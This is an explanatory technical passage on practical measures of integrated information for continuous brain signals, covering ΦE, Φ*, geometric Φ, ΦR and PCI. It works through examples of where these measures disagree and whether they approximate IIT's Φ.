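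The method may be useful for shortening answers, but it doesn't show that ii measures anything about the model's causal structure. It includes no test for memory, even though each token the model generates depends on all the text before it. The counts are also very small. One example answer has 42 tokens, and so only 41 transitions. A state that occurs once appears to have only one possible successor, which tends to raise ii, so short answers may score higher per token because there is less data. Summing over all tokens favours long answers, so it isn't obvious which effect is larger. Repeating the training with the tokens shuffled before counting would show whether their order matters.

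Langer and colleagues take the probabilities from their agents' internal model instead of estimating them from counts, so even states that rarely occur have probabilities. The agents learn to move around a racetrack without touching the walls, using two binary sensors and the model, which predicts what they will sense next. The model is memoryless by design because its next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action. Langer and colleagues changed the learning rules so that the model's units would also be conditionally independent.

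Langer and colleagues trained 1,000 agents of each size for 50,000 steps each, and compared several measures of integration with free energy, which here measures how badly an agent predicts its observations. Agents that predicted better tended to have more integrated models, and the relationship grew stronger from two units to four. It was strongest for two simpler measures of how the variables depend on one another, and weaker for Φmax and Φ. The researchers therefore see a link between prediction and integration, but not necessarily between prediction and consciousness as IIT defines it.

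The assumptions hold exactly here because Langer and colleagues built them into the agents. But the units are variables in a program that runs on an ordinary computer, so under IIT their Φ would not count as an amount of consciousness.

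## Using measures designed for continuous signals

Instead of binarising the signal, researchers can keep the voltage or blood-oxygen level as it is and use a measure designed for continuous signals. These measures need neither a finite set of states nor memoryless dynamics. But none of them is Φ, and they often give different results from one another.

### Replacing the uniform prior

Barrett and Seth's *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* starts from the 2008 version of integrated information and replaces its uniform prior with the system's observed distribution of states. The change conflicts with IIT's view that a system's causal powers don't depend on how often it visits each state, but it lets the measure work for any recorded voltage. Memory causes no difficulty either, because the recording shows how often each state follows another, so nobody has to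 work out what the system would do from an imposed starting state.

Their main measure is ΦE, where E stands for "empirical". It uses mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For a system X with parts A and B,

ΦE = I(X now; X later) − I(A now; A later) − I(B now; B later)

where I is mutual information and the researcher chooses how much later. The first term is the information that the whole carries about its own future, and the other two are what each part carries about its own. This is the "whole-minus-sum" form. As in IIT, one calculates it for different ways of cutting the system and uses the weakest cut.

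For a unit with smooth noise, ii shrinks towards zero as bins get finer, but mutual information settles at a finite value. Rescaling the signal doesn't change mutual information, so a researcher gets the same value from a signal's amplitude as from its power.

### Two signals that drive each other

Suppose that each of two signals takes half of the other's last value and adds its own noise, which is Gaussian with a variance of 1:

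A(next) = 0.5 × B + noise
B(next) = 0.5 × A + noise

Each signal's variance v settles at 4/3, the solution of v = 0.25v + 1. The two present values determine the next ones except for the noise, so the variance left after prediction is 1. For a Gaussian variable, the information gained is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variance before prediction to the variance after it, which is ½ log₂(4/3) for each signal. The two signals are uncorrelated, so the total for the whole system is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

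Neither part's current value gives any information about its own next value, because A's next value depends only on B and B's depends only on A. ΦE is therefore 0.415 bits.

This value depends on the time step. After two steps, the influence of A and B has travelled to the other signal and back, so each signal predicts itself. The parts then account for all 0.093 bits that the whole carries, so ΦE is 0.

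ΦE also depends on which quantities count as the parts. If a researcher records the sum and difference of A and B instead, each predicts only its own future, and ΦE is 0 even after one step. Barrett and Seth acknowledge that ΦE changes with the choice of coordinates. Replacing EEG channels with their principal components is one such change.

A positive ΦE is not evidence of feedback. Removing the influence of B on A lowers ΦE to 0.161 bits, but it would lower IIT's φs to 0, because signals would then travel only one way. In Barrett and Seth's simulations of eight-variable networks, a one-way chain, which has no feedback, still had a ΦE of 0.032 nats, compared with 0.065 for a one-way ring and 0.128 for a two-way ring (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

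### What the recording must be like

ΦE needs a stationary signal, one whose probabilities stay the same over time. A researcher has only one recording, so they must treat its different moments as samples from a single distribution. If the distribution changes during the recording, the calculation counts that change as prediction.

For example, suppose two unconnected signals are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and both baselines jump by 4 halfway through the recording. Each signal seems to predict itself, since a high value usually follows a high value. Applying the Gaussian formula to the whole recording gives a ΦE of −0.35 bits, although nothing in either signal affects anything later. Barrett and Seth suggest removing trends, analysing the changes between samples instead of the samples, or using short windows, which leave less data for each estimate.

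If the signals are Gaussian, the researcher only has to estimate their variances and covariances, both at the same moment and across the time step. For five signals, that means estimating 40 numbers, whereas the full transition table for five binary units has 1,024 entries.

Many signals are not Gaussian, so Barrett and Seth also introduced an autoregressive measure, ΦAR. It uses linear regression to measure how well the present predicts the past, first for the whole system and then for each part. ΦAR is calculated in the same way as Gaussian ΦE, so the two are equal when the signals are Gaussian. In nine test networks, changing the noise from Gaussian to exponential had little effect on the values. But ΦAR can miss nonlinear relationships. For example, if B's next value is A² plus noise, and A is symmetric around zero, linear regression won't detect the dependence.

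Choosing the weakest cut causes another problem. Barrett and Seth divide each cut's loss by a normalising factor to find the weakest cut, then report the loss before division, as IIT 4.0 does. In one network, two cuts had almost the same normalised loss, but their actual losses were 0.127 and 0.097. Estimates from simulated recordings jumped between these values. The estimate was close to the correct value for only six of ten recordings with 3,000 data points, and for only four of ten with 10,000. Barrett and Seth take this as a reason to doubt that ΦE measures a physical quantity.

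### How integration can become negative

*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) gives a simple case in which the whole-minus-sum form fails. Two bits never change and always have the same value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The pair carries 1 bit of information about its future. Each bit alone also carries 1 bit of information about its own future, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

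The copying pair can give the same result. While it alternates between 10 and 01, each unit's next value can be predicted from its present one. ΦE is −1 bit when calculated from the observed frequencies and +2 bits when calculated from a uniform prior. If the units very rarely make copying errors, a short recording may still contain only these two states and give −1 bit, while a recording long enough to cover all four states equally gives almost +2 bits.

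The problem is double counting. When both parts carry the same information, the formula subtracts it twice.

### Φ* and geometric Φ

*Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2015) argues that a measure of integrated information should not be negative or exceed the information in the whole system. It proposes Φ*, which meets both conditions.

Φ* compares two ways of inferring a system's past state from its present one. The first uses the true probabilities. The second, called mismatched decoding, uses probabilities that treat the parts as independent. If the first recovers I bits and the second recovers I*, then

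Φ* = I − I*

The mismatched decoder can't do better than the true one, and I* is never negative, so Φ* lies between 0 and I. In Tegmark's example, each bit reveals its own past, so the mismatched decoder recovers all the information and Φ* is 0. For the two signals that drive each other, the mismatched decoder recovers none, so Φ* is 0.415 bits, the same as ΦE.

Onoda and Akama calculated the geometric measure, Φ_G, from recordings of sleeping people. *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari, 2015) defines Φ_G as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the system's actual probability distribution to the closest distribution in which the parts no longer influence one another. Φ_G cannot be negative because it is a divergence.

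Both measures are harder to calculate than ΦE. Φ_G requires a search for the closest distribution. Φ* requires a simpler search because its mismatched decoder has only one adjustable parameter (*Geometry of Information Integration*, 2017). Researchers usually assume that the signals are Gaussian. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) corrected the Gaussian formula for Φ* that Oizumi, Amari and colleagues had published, so it is worth checking which formula an analysis used.

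Stochastic interaction, an older alternative, replaces the mutual information in ΦE with conditional entropies. It measures how much more uncertain the past becomes when the parts are considered separately. It equals the whole-minus-sum form with a uniform prior, but not with the observed distribution. It is never negative, but it can exceed the information in the whole. For the two units that always jump together to 00 or 11 at random, stochastic interaction is 1 bit even though the present state carries no information about the future, while Φ* and Φ_G are both 0.

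Tegmark considers it debatable whether this shared noise should count as integration. The same outside information enters both units, but no information passes between them. The question does not arise in IIT 4.0, which requires conditional independence and therefore excludes this pair.

### From 420 possible measures to six

Tegmark classified measures of integrated information by four choices:

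- how to approximate the system by two parts that don't affect each other (five options)
- which probabilities to compare, such as those for both moments or only for the future (four options)
- whether to treat the present state as known (three options)
- how to measure the difference between the real probabilities and the approximate ones (seven options)

This gives 420 combinations. Most are undefined, always zero or identical to others. Of the rest, Tegmark singles out six as especially attractive, including the IIT 3.0 measure.

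Measures that cut connections with uniform noise, as IIT does, have the same problem with continuous variables. Tegmark solves it by using noise with the signal's own observed distribution. One of the six measures, Φ2.5′, does this and takes the smaller of a cause value and an effect value. It remains finite for continuous signals, depends on the present state and is zero when influence runs only one way. It therefore keeps more of IIT than ΦE or Φ* does.

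For Gaussian signals, the calculation for a single cut is fast, but the number of cuts still grows exponentially with the number of signals. Tegmark proposes ignoring the weakest connections until the network falls into separate pieces, and then cutting it there. He tested this shortcut on 7,000 generated systems of 16 signals, comparing its results with a search of all 12,870 cuts of each system into equal halves. When the strongest cut lost more than twice as much as the weakest, the shortcut gave the exact value 95% of the time. When the cuts were more alike, it typically overestimated the value by up to 15%.

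### When the measures disagree

Mediano, Seth and Barrett simulated networks of eight signals with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, varying the wiring, the strength of the connections and the correlation between the noise in different signals. They compared six measures on these networks: ΦE, stochastic interaction, Φ*, Φ_G, integrated synergy and causal density. Integrated synergy measures the information about the future that the parts provide only when taken together. Causal density is the simpler statistic that Nemirovsky and colleagues also calculated for sedated volunteers. The simulation study used the same kind of cut for every measure that needs one, so that differences in how the original papers choose cuts would not affect the comparison.

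"Measuring Integrated Information: Comparison of Candidate Measures in Theory and Simulation" found that "no two measures show consistent agreement across all analyses". Only some of the measures seemed to capture the intended combination of integration between the parts and independence among them.

A smaller system shows how far apart the measures can be. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, simulated two signals in which each next value is 0.4 × A + 0.4 × B plus noise. They varied only the correlation between the two noises. The standard Gaussian formulas give these values, in bits:

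| Noise correlation | Whole | Sum of parts | ΦE | Stochastic interaction | ΦR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.03 | −0.29 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 1.38 | −0.65 | 1.24 | 0.05 |

The connections are the same in every row. As the shared noise increases, ΦE becomes negative, while stochastic interaction quadruples. If an anaesthetic increased the noise shared by two brain regions without affecting their connections, researchers analysing the same recording could report a loss of integration using ΦE and a gain using stochastic interaction.

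ΦR is a revision of ΦE that corrects the double counting by adding the shared information back once. The correction also matters in larger models, such as a whole-brain simulation in which Mediano, Rosas and colleagues increased the strength of the connections between regions. Near the strength at which the model best matches recordings of awake people, average ΦE became sharply negative, while ΦR peaked.

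### Equal values from different mechanisms

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues derived ΦR from integrated information decomposition, a more general method that sorts the information two parts carry about their future into 16 components. Information may be unique to one part, present in both, or available only from the two together. Each component pairs the form that information takes in the present with the form it takes in the future.

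The method shows that systems with the same ΦE can work quite differently. In each of these three examples, ΦE is exactly 1 bit:

| System | Rule | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | B takes A's last value, and A is random | It moves from A to B |
| Exclusive or | A turns on if exactly one of A and B was on, and B is random | The two units hold it jointly, then A holds it alone |
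| Parity | The next state is random, but the number of units that are on stays odd or even | The two units hold it jointly throughout |

ΦE is 1 bit for all three systems, but IIT 4.0 would assign them either zero or no value. In the first two, influence between the units runs only one way, so φs is 0 for the pair. The parity system has no φs because it violates conditional independence: once the present state is known, knowing A's next value reveals B's.

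The decomposition provides 15 equations for 16 unknowns, so researchers must add one of several competing definitions of shared information. ΦR in the table uses the smallest amount of information that either signal carries about either signal's future. This definition and one alternative ranked systems very similarly by ΦR across 1,053 datasets from many fields, with a correlation of 0.95. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues recommend checking results under more than one definition.

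### What changing the measure gives up

ΦE, Φ* and Φ_G average over all the states in a recording, so each has a single value for each stationary stretch, whereas IIT's quantities depend on the system's present state. Barrett and Seth accept that if such a measure were identical to consciousness, the level of consciousness would stay constant throughout each stretch. They suggest treating consciousness as a process, something the brain does, whereas IIT treats it as a capacity.

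IIT makes the distinctive claim that inactive neurons can contribute to an experience. If a network stays silent throughout a recording, however, ΦE and Φ* have no variation to analyse, so they cannot distinguish a network that could have responded from one that could not.

These measures are also computed without intervening on the system, so a common input can look like a connection. If an unrecorded unit sends random 0s and 1s to A immediately and to B one step later, the recording looks exactly like one from the copy system above, and ΦE is again 1 bit.

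Finally, these measures compare a whole system with its parts, which makes them more similar to φs than to Φ. They leave out the cause–effect structure, which consists of the distinctions and relations that IIT uses to explain what an experience is like. For example, a researcher could not use Φ* to test IIT's explanation of why visual space feels extended, because that explanation depends on how the distinctions specified by a grid of neurons overlap.

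### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues argue that researchers should call all these measures proxies for Φ rather than approximations to it. In their view, A approximates B only if both are well-defined and the difference between them has a known limit. Newton's theory of gravity approximates a rocket's path under general relativity because physicists can calculate the maximum error. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for standard of living because no formula connects the two.

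By this standard, Tegmark's shortcut is close to an approximation, since the exact value exists and he measured the error in test systems. But it approximates a chosen proxy, not Φ. Barrett and colleagues say that Φ is not well-defined for a brain, so nothing can approximate it. They add that existing proxies reflect at most two of IIT's six axioms, information and integration.

Some of IIT's developers describe the measures differently. According to Barrett and colleagues, a 2022 publication by Tononi and others calls them approximations. *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* (Boly, Sasai and colleagues, 2015), which Tononi co-authored, calls Φ* a "practical measure of integrated information". The researchers scanned six people while they watched a film, the same film with its segments out of order, and visual noise. Φ* was higher for the more meaningful material.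 They calculated it from sets of 80 brain regions, trying 1,000 random splits of each set into equal halves out of about 5 × 10²² possible ones, and called the results "extremely undersampled approximations".

That phrase refers to the limited sampling, so it concerns how well they estimated Φ*, not how close Φ* is to Φ. The result may also not reflect integration within the brain. Boly and colleagues averaged each person's responses over 30 viewings to isolate the activity evoked by the film. The film is an input common to many regions, so Φ* could rise because the regions respond to related parts of it at different times.

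The best argument for calling Φ* a measure of integrated information is its mathematical connection to IIT. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues proved that Φ* equals the 2008 measure if one replaces the observed distribution with a uniform one. They also argue that the central idea, information in the whole beyond that in its parts, is the same in every version of IIT. This connects Φ* to the 2008 measure but doesn't show that it is close to Φmax or to the Φ of IIT 4.0.

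Barrett and colleagues' claim that Φ is undefined for brains is open to dispute. If matter consists of finitely many memoryless binary units, as IIT's developers assume, a brain may have a definite Φ that nobody can calculate. Even then, nobody has established a limit on how far Φ*, ΦE or a Φ calculated with PyPhi from binarised recordings could be from that value. All three are therefore more accurately called proxies, whether or not one accepts IIT's assumptions about matter.

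A measure can be useful without approximating Φ. Barrett and colleagues consider the perturbational complexity index (PCI) the most successful proxy. To calculate it, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the response with EEG, convert the recording to 0s and 1s, and measure how much a compression algorithm shortens the result. A varied response is harder to compress and gives a higher PCI. PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries.

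Unlike ΦE and Φ*, PCI involves an intervention, although a single pulse does not come close to setting a brain to each of its possible states. Arsiwalla and Verschure point out in *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness* (2018) that compression measures how varied a signal is but does not directly measure integration. Barrett and colleagues add that the PCI results also fit other theories of consciousness, including global neuronal workspace theory, which explains consciousness in terms of information shared across the brain.
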